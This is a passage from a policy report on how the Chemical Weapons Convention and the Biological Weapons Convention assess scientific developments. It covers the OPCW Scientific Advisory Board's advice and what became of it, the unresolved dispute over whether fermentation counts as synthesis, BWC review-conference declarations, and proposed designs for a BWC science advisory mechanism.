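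The other complaint is stronger. The treaty permits law enforcement without excluding this kind of chemical. A decision that removes part of a permitted purpose looks a lot like an amendment, and a single negative vote would have defeated an amendment. The simplified procedure was not available because the exemption is in Article II, not in an annex. The sponsors answer that they took nothing away, because spraying a crowd or a building with an agent whose dose nobody can control was never legitimate law enforcement. The board's advice gives that answer considerable support, but ten governments voted against the decision.

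The ten votes against the decision affect its legal weight. By the reasoning in the whaling judgment, a reading that ten parties openly rejected is not an agreement between the parties, and the CWC does not expressly give the Conference power to settle the treaty's meaning by majority vote. The 85 governments in favour were also fewer than half of the OPCW's 193 members, and the other 98 neither supported nor opposed it. The Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021) therefore seems to go too far when it describes the result as forbidding this use in national law enforcement. *Treating People Like Roaches*, a post on the legal blog Law in Action that welcomed the decision, accepts that the ten opponents may not feel constrained by it.

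The decision does constrain the governments that voted for it, which would find it very hard to defend their own police using such a chemical. But those were mostly not the governments that the United States was worried about. The board also continued its scientific work on these chemicals, which OPCW (2022) lists among the matters still under consideration the following year.

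## The OPCW Scientific Advisory Board and what became of its advice

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board advised on both the Novichok agents and the chemicals for policing, but it had no power to decide either matter. How much its advice achieves depends on who has to act on it. The OPCW's own staff have put much of it into practice. Advice that required governments to agree has achieved much less, and governments seem never to have settled one question they sent to the board in 1998.

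### How the board works

France first proposed a scientific council in 1987, while states were still negotiating the CWC. According to The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC*, France argued that new science could undermine the planned verification system. The idea was vague enough that nobody had a fundamental objection. The treaty kept some of this vagueness because negotiators disagreed about how to divide responsibility between the Director-General and governments. The commission preparing for the OPCW's launch worked for more than four years without agreeing on the Scientific Advisory Board's terms of reference. The Conference of the States Parties adopted them in December 1997, and the board first met in September 1998.

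Article VIII of the treaty requires the Director-General to set up the board so that he can give specialised scientific advice to the Conference, the Executive Council and states parties. Formally, the board advises governments only through him. He appoints its members for their expertise after consulting states parties.

The 25 members serve in a personal capacity, for three-year terms that the Director-General can renew once. According to UNIDIR (2026), membership is also informally balanced by region and gender. Governments may not instruct members, but the Director-General can appoint only people whom governments nominate. When he wanted more expertise in biology on the board in 2014, he had to encourage states to nominate people who had it. Turnover is high. Four new members joined in January 2025, and seven of the 25 were due to leave at the end of that year.

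The board usually meets once a year, and twice in each of the two years before a review conference. The 1997 decision funded travel and daily expenses for one meeting a year, and allowed further meetings only if they cost the OPCW nothing. Much of the board's other work therefore depends on voluntary contributions to a trust fund.

When a subject needs closer study, the Director-General can set up a temporary working group. He writes the group's terms of reference in consultation with its chair. Hotchkiss and Clapham, of the OPCW's permanent staff, explain that these groups combine board members with outside experts and often last two years. Each group presents its findings at the end.

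The board does not have to be unanimous. In 1999 it considered whether the treaty should treat a salt of a scheduled chemical the same way as the chemical itself. Most members thought it should, and noted that drug laws already treat morphine and morphine sulphate alike. The board also recorded a dissenting view that the conclusion might need more data. At UNIDIR's meeting in August 2026, speakers with experience of several advisory bodies said that openly recording a disagreement in the final report is often more useful than leaving it out. Recording dissent also makes it harder for one member to block the advice, which matters on a board whose members come from rival states.

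### The path of one report

The working group on the convergence of chemistry and biology illustrates the procedure. Companies were making more chemicals with enzymes and living cells, and the OPCW needed to know what this meant for a treaty written mainly with conventional chemical plants in mind. The group first met in 2011, and the board adopted the group's final report, OPCW's *Convergence of Chemistry and Biology* (2014), on 27 June 2014. The report contains 19 recommendations.

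The Director-General replied ten weeks later in a note to the Executive Council, OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Twenty-First Session* (2014). He agreed with the recommendations, and an annex set out what he planned to do about each. Some of it had already been done, since the group's chair, William Kane, had presented the report to a meeting of BWC experts in August.

Most of the recommendations were easy to accept. Eight of the 19 were for the board, or a working group under it, to keep monitoring or reviewing something. Others were for the Secretariat to broaden its knowledge, look at new equipment or keep attending BWC meetings. The annex suggested that a second group might take up the first 11 recommendations in 2016 or 2017, but the next group, due to start in early 2018, dealt with methods of investigation.

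Only recommendation 18, on the meaning of "produced by synthesis", would have changed what states had to declare. The Director-General could not settle the meaning himself. He wrote that another working group, on verification, was examining the technical side, and that the Secretariat would then consult industry and draft policy proposals.

### Advice that the OPCW followed

The board has had a clear effect on how the OPCW identifies chemicals. Analysts compare their results with reference data in the OPCW Central Analytical Database. In February 2008 the board recommended adding data on several kinds of unscheduled chemicals, including riot control agents and the breakdown products of scheduled chemicals. On 13 October 2017, more than nine years later, the Council agreed to include unscheduled chemicals. This was less than five months before someone used an unscheduled nerve agent in Salisbury.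 By 2019 the Council was approving new data on both scheduled and unscheduled chemicals.

Commercial secrecy may explain part of the delay. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Twenty-Sixth Session* (2017) notes that states parties may limit inspectors to identifying only scheduled chemicals on site, to protect sensitive information. A government with a large chemical industry might well hesitate to give inspectors the means to recognise more of what its companies make.

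The OPCW dealt with riot control agents faster. The Director-General asked the board which chemicals met the treaty's definition of a riot control agent, and the board named 17. The Secretariat published the list in May 2014. The list did not need a vote, because the board was only applying an existing definition to known chemicals. It also did not address the older dispute about whether the general purpose criterion covers these agents.

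The work on education went furthest. A temporary working group studied how to teach chemists about the treaty, and the Conference later created a separate Advisory Board on Education and Outreach. By August 2019 the new board had held eight sessions, and by 2024 it was running online courses. But its remit is narrow. When members of the scientific board asked in 2024 whether the education board could help small and medium-sized chemical companies understand the rules, its secretary replied that this was outside its mandate and would need the support of the Director-General or the Secretariat.

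These are real results, and two required a decision by governments. None obliged a government to accept inspectors at more of its factories.

### Whether fermentation counts as synthesis

The CWC requires states to declare some factories that produce no scheduled chemicals, since a plant that can make one organic chemical may be able to make another. Under Part IX of its Verification Annex, a state must list every site that "produced by synthesis" more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled discrete organic chemicals (individually identifiable carbon compounds) in the previous year. The threshold is 30 tonnes for a plant making an unscheduled discrete organic chemical that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine.

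The treaty does not specify whether "synthesis" includes production by enzymes or living cells. OPCW documents call these biomediated processes, and the most familiar is fermentation. In brewing, yeast turns sugar into ethanol, a discrete organic chemical. Governments would therefore have to declare large breweries as chemical plants if "synthesis" included biomediated processes. If it did not, a factory could use engineered microbes to make hundreds of tonnes of a chemical without ever appearing in a declaration.

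The Conference chose the broad reading for scheduled chemicals in December 1997. In November 1998 it referred the question about unscheduled chemicals to the board.

According to a September 1999 account by Will Carpenter, who had represented American chemical manufacturers during the treaty negotiations, the board reached conclusions on three matters: salts, the reporting of ricin, and synthesis. The Director-General accepted those on ricin and salts and recommended that the Conference endorse them. On synthesis he only reported the board's conclusion and invited the Executive Council to consider it that September. The Conference called for further study of all three until May 2000. It later adopted a decision on reporting ricin production that took the board's advice into account, while synthesis stayed on the Council's agenda.

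The board returned to the term in 2012, concluding that it should cover "any process designed for the formation of a chemical substance". The convergence group used the same words in 2014, and the verification group made recommendations on the point in 2015. *Survey on Biomediated Processes* (OPCW, 2016) records that the board stood by its 2012 conclusion when the OPCW asked it to reconsider. The survey also invited states parties to work out how many more sites they would have to declare if they adopted the board's reading without exemptions.

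OPCW's *Results of the Survey on Biomediated Processes* (2017) reports replies from thirty-two countries. Twelve already declared sites regardless of the process used, although four of these made exceptions, such as for alcoholic drinks. Seventeen did not, and three did not answer the question. The same kind of factory was therefore open to inspection in some countries but not declared in others.

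The replies gave these approximate numbers of additional sites, sorted by what their products are for:

| Intended use | Additional sites |
|---|---|
| Food and drink | 2,904 |
| Ethanol as a biofuel | 112 |
| Other biofuels | 70 |
| Ethanol for other purposes | 30 |
| Medicines and health | 23 |
| Acetic acid for human consumption | 4 |
| Food additives | 3 |
| Making other organic chemicals | 3 |
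| Cosmetics | 1 |

Food and drink make up more than 90 percent of the total. The survey estimated that about 60 sites would remain if states exempted food, drink and biofuels.

States could have compromised by accepting the board's reading but exempting the breweries and fuel plants. On these figures, they would have had to declare only a few dozen more factories, but the count is incomplete. Nine of the 32 respondents could not give a precise number, and the board noted that five major chemical-producing countries had not replied. China, Germany and India are all missing from the published list of respondents, and their fermentation industries could change the total considerably.

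The survey also gave mixed evidence on whether the extra plants mattered to the treaty. Many of them make a single product, so they would be harder to convert to another chemical than multipurpose plants that work in batches. But their equipment was mostly made of the same materials as in ordinary chemical plants, chiefly stainless steel, so it gives no obvious reason to ignore them. Many respondents could not say how their plants were configured.

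The Secretariat discussed the results with states parties in 2017. Several delegations could support moving towards a Council decision, and others wanted more time. The Council does not appear to have settled the question since.

The board had given a clear answer and repeated it, so scientific uncertainty does not explain nearly two decades of delay. The answer itself may be partly to blame. It is hard to dispute as chemistry, but governments had to decide which factories were worth declaring and inspecting, and a definition that includes every large brewery does not help them much. Whether a word in a treaty covers brewing is also partly a legal question, on which chemists have no special authority. In October 2017 the board reached a similar view, which would have been a better starting point in 1998. It suggested that the argument over chemical and biological processes might be distracting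 from whether a plant was relevant to the treaty's purpose, and that a risk assessment could help.

### What the other working groups led to

The verification group, which reported in June 2015, had already recommended that the OPCW weigh risks and benefits in verification and concentrate on the areas most dangerous to the treaty. A workshop in Zagreb repeated the recommendation in October 2017 and added that this risk-based approach could include relevant chemicals outside the schedules.

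In 2019 the Secretariat formed an internal team to make industry verification more effective and efficient. The OPCW's *Updated Matrix on Actionable Items Identified at the Third Review Conference* (2020) lists that team as a response to a request from the 2013 review conference, so the working group was at most partly responsible for it.

The next group studied investigative science and technology, the methods investigators use to establish what happened at the scene of a suspected chemical attack. The June 2018 vote on naming those responsible for attacks made the subject much more important while the group was working. The group completed its report at the end of 2019. The main visible result was another working group, on chemical forensics, which the Director-General set up in 2024 to build on the earlier findings. Chemical forensics uses clues such as impurities to work out where a chemical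 came from.

A group on the analysis of biotoxins has had more direct results. The OPCW relies on a network of designated laboratories in member states, which must pass regular proficiency tests. In 2024 the OPCW ran its first trial proficiency test for biotoxins. This partly addresses the neglect of toxins described earlier, since laboratories that can identify a toxin can at least confirm an attack.

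Work on the medical part of the biotoxins advice has progressed more slowly. The group's first recommendation was to bring doctors and vets together to compile what they know about diagnosing and treating toxin exposure. The board was still asking for a workshop on this in April 2025, according to OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025).

The forensics group's final report, OPCW's *Chemical Forensics* (2026), came out in April 2026, which is too recent to judge by its effects. Its draft proposals from June 2025 give an idea of what the group wanted. They appear in OPCW's *Summary of the Fifth Meeting* (2025):

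- a database that combines published knowledge with reference data on the traces different production routes leave behind;
- proficiency tests that bring in forensic questions, such as whether two samples match, possibly through an optional exercise;
- closer attention to a new international standard for forensic science.

The database is the most ambitious of these and the hardest to fill. To compare the chemicals from two attacks, an expert calculates how much more likely the evidence is if the chemicals share an origin than if they do not, which requires data from many samples of known origin. The group found that such data on chemical warfare agents were lacking, and it discussed how to encourage states parties to share theirs. The board had faced the same difficulty with the Novichok agents.

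Earlier experience with voluntary exercises is not encouraging either. From 2015 to 2023, the OPCW's tests for laboratories included an optional forensic sample that did not count towards the score. The laboratories that took part improved, but participation fell from 2020 and the OPCW dropped the exercise, partly because of the pandemic. It has since planned a new exercise, Icarus, in which laboratories match samples under realistic conditions.

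### Two review conferences without an agreed report

Every five years the board writes a longer report for the CWC's review conference. The report is the board's best opportunity to get an answer from all the states parties at once.

Preparation for the 2018 review conference involved three temporary working groups, seven board sessions and four international workshops. The Secretariat counted 25 meetings and 30 reports in all. 276 people from 56 states parties took part, and board members heard 405 presentations. The OPCW issued the board's report on 30 April 2018, nearly seven months before the conference. The dispute over responsibility for attacks left the conference without an agreed report of its own, so the states parties did not respond collectively to any of the board's recommendations.

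The conference met in May 2023 and again ended without an agreed final report. The board's report had been ready since February, and the Director-General had stressed its importance to the conference the previous autumn. In both years the board's work was available, but political obstacles prevented agreement.

The 2013 conference did agree on a report, and the Council told the Secretariat to keep a table of everything the conference had requested. The Secretariat was still updating that table in 2020, noting progress on each item. An agreed report can therefore lead to follow-up, but its requests may be modest. On scientific advice, the conference merely encouraged the Director-General to keep providing it.

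The board has continued to cite the 2023 report, which recommended a workshop where experts could exchange information on the chemicals added to the schedules in 2019. OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024) repeated the recommendation, and the board made it again in 2025, when it noted that the published literature on these chemicals had grown. A workshop doesn't require consensus among states parties, so the failure of the conference cannot fully explain the delay.

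### Objections to the arrangement

The OPCW's board gives some of its advice without being asked, although boards of this kind are often said to advise only on request. Developments in science and technology have been a standing item on its agenda since 2012, and its session reports regularly contain recommendations made on its own initiative. In OPCW (2023), for instance, it proposed a workshop on emerging technology because its discussions had convinced it that a broader look was needed.

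The Board cannot start a major study itself, because only the Director-General sets up working groups. In May 2024 it recommended a group on AI, which began work on 1 January 2025. In its 2023 report it had recommended a group on chemicals that act on the central nervous system, and it raised the subject again in 2024, but by April 2025 it was asking only for a workshop. Money or staff time may explain why the Director-General set up one group and not the other.

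Another difficulty is that the Director-General stands between the board and governments. He appoints the board's members and writes the working groups' terms of reference, and the board's secretary is on his staff. A Director-General who wanted to avoid an awkward subject could do so quietly in several ways.

There are good safeguards against the Director-General suppressing the board's advice once the board has given it. The OPCW publishes the board's reports, and the chair briefs states parties directly. The Director-General also responds formally to the reports, so anyone can compare what the board recommended with what he accepted. In 2021 he responded positively to the board's session report, according to OPCW (2022). Having the board report to him also has a practical advantage, because he runs the staff who carry out most of its advice. The board said in 2017 that involving operational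 staff in its discussions improved its advice. If it reported only to governments, it would be further from the staff who have most often acted on that advice.

The board's reliance on voluntary funding is harder to defend. In 2014 the Director-General thanked Britain and Australia for contributions that made working group meetings possible, and the European Union paid for the Zagreb workshop in 2017. Wealthy governments that pay for extra studies can influence which subjects the board examines in depth, even if they never try to influence its conclusions. States that distrust those donors may then dismiss the results more easily.

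The donors have become more varied, with Mexico and the Philippines contributing to the trust fund by 2025. There is no evidence that a donor has shaped a finding. Still, the OPCW's members could remove the suspicion of donor influence by paying for the working groups from the regular budget, as they already do for the annual session.

The most serious weakness is that states parties have no duty to answer the board. The case for leaving them free is that advice and decisions should stay separate, because the board's independence depends partly on its advice not being binding. If a recommendation obliged governments to act, they would choose nominees much more carefully, and members would come under pressure to avoid conclusions that their own governments disliked.

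Governments could be required to reply to the board's advice without having to agree with it. The Council already does this for proposals to change the schedules: it must send states parties a recommendation, with reasons, within 90 days. It has no such deadline for the board's advice, so the governments that did not want a decision on synthesis only had to ask for more time.

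## How BWC review conferences have handled science since 1980

The BWC's states parties review the science themselves at their review conferences, without a scientific board to advise them. The treaty's only guidance is a sentence in Article XII, quoted by Revill and colleagues, under which a review "shall take into account any new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention". Governments have repeatedly used the conferences to confirm that the ban covers new biology, but they have rarely agreed on which parts of that biology should worry them.

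### What Article XII leaves open

Article XII does not specify who should assess the science or require the review to produce a finding. It also sets no minimum time for the discussion, so a conference could comply by spending one afternoon on biology.

The article also required only one conference, five years after the treaty entered into force, and set no regular interval for later ones. When that conference met in March 1980, governments disagreed widely on whether and when to hold another, and they settled on a second one between 1985 and 1990. Later conferences agreed on the five-year interval. The Sixth BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (2006) recommended that conferences "continue to be held at least every five years". The *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) reaffirmed this, although the pandemic had delayed that conference until six years after the previous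 one.

Revill and colleagues trace some governments' calls for a more systematic review of science to a statement by Argentina at the 1980 conference.

### The additional understandings on Article I

When a review conference goes well, it ends with a final declaration that takes the treaty article by article. The passages on Article I contain the additional understandings about what the ban covers. In outline, they developed like this:

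| Conference | What states parties declared about science and the ban |
|---|---|
| 1980 | Article I had proved comprehensive enough to cover recent developments. |
| 1986 | The ban applies to developments in microbiology, genetic engineering and biotechnology. It covers toxins from microbes, animals and plants, and their synthetic analogues. |
| 1991 | The ban covers agents and toxins that someone has altered, and those that harm animals or plants as well as humans. |
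| 1996 | Molecular biology and applications of genome studies join the list of fields. The ban also covers components of agents and toxins. |
| 2001–2002 | No declaration. |
| 2006 | The ban applies to all developments in the life sciences and in other relevant fields of science. |
| 2011 | The same, with a note that annual meetings would now have a standing agenda item on science. |
| 2016 | The same wording on coverage. |
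| 2022 | No declaration. |

All these entries confirm that the BWC covers the fields they name. Between 1986 and 1996 delegates kept adding fields to a list, in some cases years after the research had become important. In 2006 they replaced the list with a general statement. This was sensible because a government could have argued that a field missing from the list was exempt.

From 1986 to 1996, the conferences also said they were conscious of apprehensions about the named fields and about the possibility of misuse. This told readers which areas of research were causing concern, though it was hardly a risk assessment. In its 2006 general statement on Article I, the conference expressed no concern about any field. It came closest under Article X, on peaceful cooperation, where it recognised that recent developments in biotechnology could increase the potential for misuse as well as for cooperation,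 but did not say which developments or how.

The 2006 text also leaves out synthetic analogues, referring only to toxins "regardless of their origin and method of production". The 1986 understanding, which has not lapsed, brings synthetic versions of toxins within the ban. It is the closest that states parties have come to answering the question about modified bioregulators described earlier, but it does not explain how far a molecule can differ from the natural toxin and still count as an analogue. The Implementation Support Unit keeps an overview of understandings from all the conferences. *Background documents*, a page from VERTIC, a London organisation that works on treaty verification, describes the overview as only a guide and the original declarations as authoritative. Neither the overview nor the declarations give much help in deciding whether a particular hormone derivative is a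 toxin.

The conferences have been more useful on whether the convention bans the use of biological weapons, a question unrelated to new science. Article I does not mention use, and Iran formally proposed an amendment to add it to the article and to the treaty's title. The 2006 conference encouraged states parties to send their views on the proposal to the depositary governments. In the same declaration, it reaffirmed that using biological agents or toxins for anything but peaceful purposes "is effectively a violation of Article I". This reading applies to all states parties, whereas an amendment would have bound only those that accepted it.

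### How delegates get from papers to a text

Before each conference, a secretariat circulates a background paper on new science. Governments supply much of the content, and some put in much more effort than others. In 1996, their contributions ranged from a single sentence to several pages. The 2006 paper also drew on information from international organisations, but the preparatory committee asked for the 2022 paper to be compiled from states' submissions alone.

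The science paper was almost an afterthought in preparations for the 2022 review conference. Lentzos records in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation* that the committee requested eight background papers in December 2021, on subjects such as finances, compliance and membership, and added one on science in April 2022.

No one in this process is assigned to judge the submissions. The Implementation Support Unit prepares the paper, but it started with three staff, and the 2006 conference did not include assessing science among its tasks. If two governments submitted conflicting accounts of the same technology, the unit could include both in the paper.

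The conference then turns to drafting, which CBW Events' *The Ninth BWC Review Conference* (2022) describes as having two stages. In a "first reading", a committee of all the states parties goes through the articles and collects proposals without much discussion. In a "second reading", delegates debate the proposals. According to the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP), the compilation delegates used in 2022 was the text of the 2016 declaration with the new proposals inserted.

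Delegates start from the last agreed text and need consensus to change it, so they mostly keep the existing wording, which explains much of the table. For example, both the third conference's *Final Document* (1991) and the 2006 declaration describe Article I as the provision that defines the treaty's scope.

Review conferences also have little time for science. In 2022 the committee first met on a Wednesday afternoon, when it heard proposals that did not belong under any article and then completed the first reading of Articles I to III. By Friday morning it had finished all the articles. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, sees a general problem in conferences having to review the treaty and negotiate a document about the review at the same time. Delegates end up discussing the wording of the final text instead of the issues.

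### The annual meetings

The 2001 conference collapsed over verification. Delegates had a draft final declaration on the morning of 7 December, the last day. The United States, which had already rejected the draft protocol, then proposed ending the mandate of the group negotiating the protocol. The president suspended the conference for a year. When it resumed in November 2002, states parties agreed on a programme of annual meetings and abandoned the declaration. They therefore agreed no new understanding of Article I between 1996 and 2006, when scientists published the human genome.

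The annual meetings lasted, and in theory they solved the problem of infrequent reviews by letting governments discuss science every year. But none of the five topics in the programme for 2003 to 2005 was a general review of science. The closest was codes of conduct for scientists. The programme for 2007 to 2010 included preventing the misuse of advances in biology through oversight, education and codes of conduct, but states parties took up that topic only in 2008.

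In 2011 the review conference made science a standing agenda item for 2012 to 2015. It also set a theme for each year, beginning with enabling technologies such as DNA sequencing in 2012 and ending with production and delivery in 2015. The reports from those years contain some agreed paragraphs, mostly in general terms, on the benefits and possible misuse of scientific advances.

Revill and colleagues summarise the many faults that the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of the world's science academies, found in these meetings. Fixing the topics years ahead made it hard to consider fast-moving developments in time. Too many contributions came from non-specialists, and policy arguments got mixed up with technical ones. Invited experts presented advances without explaining what they meant for the treaty, and specific questions from states parties went unanswered.

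The 2016 conference could have fixed some of this. Britain had submitted a paper on a future science review process that April, according to SIPRI. The conference agreed on a declaration that reviewed the articles and confirmed that Article I covers all of biology, but it did not agree on a substantive programme for the years ahead. It decided only that states parties would meet in December 2017 to try again to agree on one, so the standing item lapsed and there was no meeting of experts in 2017.

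### What happened to the 2019 science meeting

In December 2017 states parties agreed to meet for twelve days a year from 2018 to 2020. Eight of those days went to five meetings of experts, including two days for the meeting on science and technology, known as MX2. In reviewing new developments, MX2 was to pay "particular attention to positive implications". This emphasis reflects the importance that many developing countries attach to the treaty's promise of peaceful cooperation.

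Yury Nikolaichik of Belarus chaired the 2019 session in Geneva on 31 July and 2 August. The BWC Meeting of Experts' *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts* (2019) lists 96 national delegations and 31 non-governmental organisations and research institutes. States parties could send anyone, so the delegates were not necessarily experts.

There was plenty to discuss. States parties submitted seven working papers:

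- Germany, with the Netherlands, Sweden and later Chile as co-sponsors, proposed an advisory forum of scientific experts.
- Australia wrote about synthetic biology.
- The United States and Britain each submitted a paper on assessing risks.
- Switzerland and Iran wrote more generally about relevant developments, and Venezuela did so on behalf of the non-aligned states.

Several governments, the OPCW and the World Health Organization also gave technical presentations. Three independent experts spoke as guests. One presented technologies that could help against severe pandemics, and another explained frameworks for discussing risks systematically. All three came from American institutions. One delegation stressed the need for researchers from more regions, and the chair replied that every state party was free to nominate guests.

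The agreed part of the report lists who presented which paper and which countries took part in the discussion. Under each of the four substantive agenda items, it summarizes the debate in one sentence: "Various views were expressed during the consideration of this agenda item." States parties adopted this by consensus but agreed on no findings about any technology.

The substance of the discussion appears only in an annex that the chair, Nikolaichik, wrote on his own responsibility. The meeting noted that his paper "had not been agreed and had no status". His fair-minded summary mentions genome editing, synthetic biology and several other fields. It records that delegates cited examples of research with potential for misuse, but it doesn't name the examples or compare their risks. Nikolaichik found broad support for a systematic review process, but reported that some states parties questioned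 the need for a new mechanism and that delegates warned against too simple a comparison with the OPCW's board.

One state party asked the meeting to recommend a scientific committee that would assess developments and advise states parties. Some delegations objected on procedural grounds, others disliked the wording, and several preferred a more neutral endorsement of a structured review. The proposal ended up in the chair's annex.

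The annex then went to the annual political meeting in December 2019. The meeting's chair, Yann Hwang of France, worked with the chairs of the experts' meetings to collect the year's proposals in an aide-mémoire, so that the 2020 meetings and the review conference could build on them. CBW Events reports that one delegation blocked the aide-mémoire's publication as an official document and gave no reason. It appeared on the meeting's website instead.

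The pandemic delayed the 2020 meetings until 2021. In its final document, the Ninth BWC Review Conference in 2022 regretted that states parties had reached no consensus on the experts' deliberations or on any outcomes. By contrast, the annual meetings of 2003, 2004 and 2005 had produced agreed outcome documents, which the 2006 conference endorsed. Ljupčo Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, who had chaired the 2018 political meeting, told the 2022 conference that the programme had achieved quite a lot on substance but "very little on making effective use of that substance".

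The science meeting had some value. Officials from many countries heard the same briefings, and some presumably took ideas home for their own laws and laboratories. The support Nikolaichik recorded for a review mechanism also helps explain why the idea survived the next conference. But the members reached no shared conclusions about genome editing, so a government that missed the meeting had none to consult.

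### The conference of 2022

The 2022 final document contains no article-by-article review. Its two parts cover the organisation of the conference and its decisions and recommendations. The committee of all the states parties met eleven times to go through the articles but could not reach consensus, so its compilation of proposals stayed a separate paper. On 16 December, the last day, the president presented a draft final declaration, which also failed.

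According to CBW Events, almost every statement that mentioned science review favoured making it continuing and systematic, although governments had different ideas about its structure. Iran instead emphasised the need for "tangible results for developing states". The deepest disagreement was over Articles V and VI, which deal with consultations and complaints, rather than over science. Russia had accused the United States of funding weapons-related work in Ukrainian laboratories, and Guthrie found it hard to see what common statement on Article VI could have been possible.

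Review conferences try to adopt a single final document by consensus, so a dispute over one article can also block the text agreed on all the others. This happened in 2001, when states disagreed about verification.

In CBW Events, Guthrie considers the loss of the article-by-article review less important than the loss of the solemn declaration, the political statement that normally opens the final declaration, because delegates did go through the articles, both at the conference and at the preparatory meeting in April. The loss of the review is also less worrying for Article I because nobody withdrew the understandings recorded up to 2016, so they still stand.

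The conference did decide to develop a mechanism to assess new science bearing on the treaty and advise states parties about it, and it asked the new BWC Working Group to recommend how to set it up. This was the first time a review conference had committed to such a mechanism. The conference did not settle the body's membership or powers, which states parties are still negotiating. It paired the decision with a similar one on a cooperation mechanism under Article X.

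Smaller proposals fared worse. Several delegations had asked for a science officer in the Implementation Support Unit. The conference gave the unit one more post, for 2023 to 2027, but did not specify that the person should work on science. Delegates also dropped a widely supported endorsement of the Tianjin Guidelines, a set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct. States parties had first discussed such codes in the 2003–2005 programme, then again in 2008 and at the science meetings. The Arms Control Association's *BWC Review Conference Dispatch* notes that many ambitious proposals with support from several regions were missing from the final document.

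### Has confirming the ban been enough?

The old method is more defensible than its critics sometimes admit. A purpose-based ban can still erode if governments argue that it never covered some new technique, but the declarations make that argument very hard to sustain. A government that claimed in 2026 that synthetic biology fell outside Article I would be contradicting texts that states parties, perhaps including itself, had agreed by consensus from 1986 onwards. This protection costs little, needs no scientific staff, and remains in place when a conference fails. The declarations also helped with a real weakness in Article I, which does not explicitly prohibit the use of biological weapons.

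However, the conferences have used this method on a fairly easy question. Article I, in the treaty text that UNODA reproduces, already covers agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". Confirming that this includes genetically engineered agents is useful mainly against a government arguing in bad faith. Delegates could have agreed the 2006 statement on science without reading any background papers, and it would have been just as correct. Harder questions, such as how different an analogue can be and still be covered, or how to treat design software, need someone to study the science and say how the treaty applies to it.

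Article XII asks the states parties to take the science into account together, which weighs against the argument that assessing risk was never the conferences' job and can be left to national governments. Some governments can do it themselves, and the United States and Britain brought their own papers on risk assessment to Geneva in 2019. But a country with few biologists still has to decide which research to oversee and which exports to control, and a sentence confirming that the Convention covers everything gives it very little help with those decisions.

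Judging by the record, the old method has worked as a way of maintaining the law but has mostly failed as a review of science. The annual meetings did not change this, because their conclusions also needed consensus. Even the legal maintenance is now overdue. The next review conference must take place by the end of 2027, and if it meets then, eleven years will have passed since states parties last agreed on a statement of what Article I covers.

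## Design choices for a dedicated BWC science mechanism

The 2022 review conference decided to develop a science mechanism but left its design to the new Working Group. Governments had been proposing such a body since 1980, so the group had many designs to choose from. Governments have argued mostly about membership, with some wanting a small committee of experts and others a body open to every state party.

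States parties also have to decide who will appoint the scientific advisers, send them questions and pass their answers to governments. This choice gets less attention than others and may matter more. At the OPCW, the Director-General does all three jobs. The BWC has no director-general. If states parties keep these jobs for themselves and act by consensus, a single government can stop the work at any of these steps.

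### Proposals from 1980 to 2022

The main proposals, as Revill and colleagues and Switzerland's *Need to establish a BWC Science and Technology Review Process* (2017) record them, were:

| Date | Who proposed it | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Argentina | A system for the periodic evaluation of science |
| 1986 | Soviet Union, Hungary, East Germany | A group of scientists to study developments relevant to compliance |
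| 2001 | European Union | A scientific advisory panel |
| 2006 | Twelve Latin American states | Meetings of government experts to analyse new biology |
| 2011 | India; Australia, Japan and New Zealand | A systematic review, held annually in the second proposal |
| 2013–2015 | Switzerland | A dedicated review structure |
| April 2016 | Russia | A committee of 20 experts |
| April 2016 | United States; Britain; Finland, Norway and Sweden | Bodies to which every state party could send experts |
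| August 2016 | Spain | A politically independent technical body |
| November 2016 | The review conference's president | A working group open to all states parties |
| 2019 | Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, later Chile | A forum of 21 experts |

Russia's plan for a committee was unusually complete. Russia's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2016) included a draft decision, terms of reference and rules of procedure, so the review conference could have adopted it after filling in little more than the number of seats. Russia complained that the existing meetings left only about four and a half hours a year for recent science. The committee's experts would serve for five years, report annually and prepare a combined report for the next review conference. In a presentation that April, Russia (2016) described the committee as a combination of "proven and time tested elements"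 from other international bodies.

The Western papers of that spring favoured open bodies. Britain wanted government experts to meet for a week each year on subjects chosen by the annual meeting of states parties. The United States proposed letting each state party nominate one or two technical experts. But the dispute was not simply between Russia and the West, because the forum that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden proposed in 2019 looked much more like Russia's committee than the American plan. Sweden had by then endorsed both models.

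In 2017 Switzerland saw a "significant degree of convergence" among the proposals. They did agree on the need for a mechanism, but not on who should belong to it. *Staring at disarmament’s Rubik Cube*, written by The Trench before the 2022 conference, separates these two kinds of agreement. States first have to accept that a mechanism is necessary, which may involve trading their acceptance for something else they want. Only then can they settle its purpose and membership. They did not reach that second stage in 2016. According to The Trench, Iran forced the removal of many passages on future work from the draft final document, apparently to prepare for resuming talks on a legally binding protocol.

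The 2022 decision also left the science mechanism's membership unsettled. States parties called the cooperation mechanism "open to all States Parties" but did not say this about the science mechanism, according to the text reprinted in the BWC's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

### What governments told UNIDIR

Revill and colleagues tried to find out which designs governments could accept. They compared 20 scientific advisory bodies outside the BWC, interviewed 19 people with experience of such bodies, read past proposals and ran the survey of states parties described earlier. Of the 42 governments that replied, 17 belonged to the Western Group, 7 to the Eastern European Group and 18 to the Non-Aligned Movement and Other States, whose members are mostly developing countries.

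Among the governments that answered, 23 preferred a body with a limited number of participants and 12 preferred an open one. The Western and non-aligned groups were each divided. Germany was a partner in the project and had its own proposal, but Revill and colleagues give the arguments for both models and also explore a combination. Under the consensus rule, one government that insisted on a seat for everyone could block a small committee, even if a large majority supported it.

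### Three models

A small expert committee would have 20 to 30 members, whom states parties nominate for their expertise. Members would serve for several years, learn how the treaty works and write reports together, which is hard to do in a meeting whose participants keep changing. They could meet twice a year and finish a report within the year. But a committee this small would have a narrower range of expertise. The OPCW's 25 board members already need temporary working groups to cover chemistry, and a BWC committee would have to do the same or call on a roster of outside specialists. Some governments would also find the committee hard to accept. If it had 25 members from different countries, 164 of the 189 states parties would have no national on it, and one survey respondent held that all states parties have a right to take part in any discussion under the treaty.

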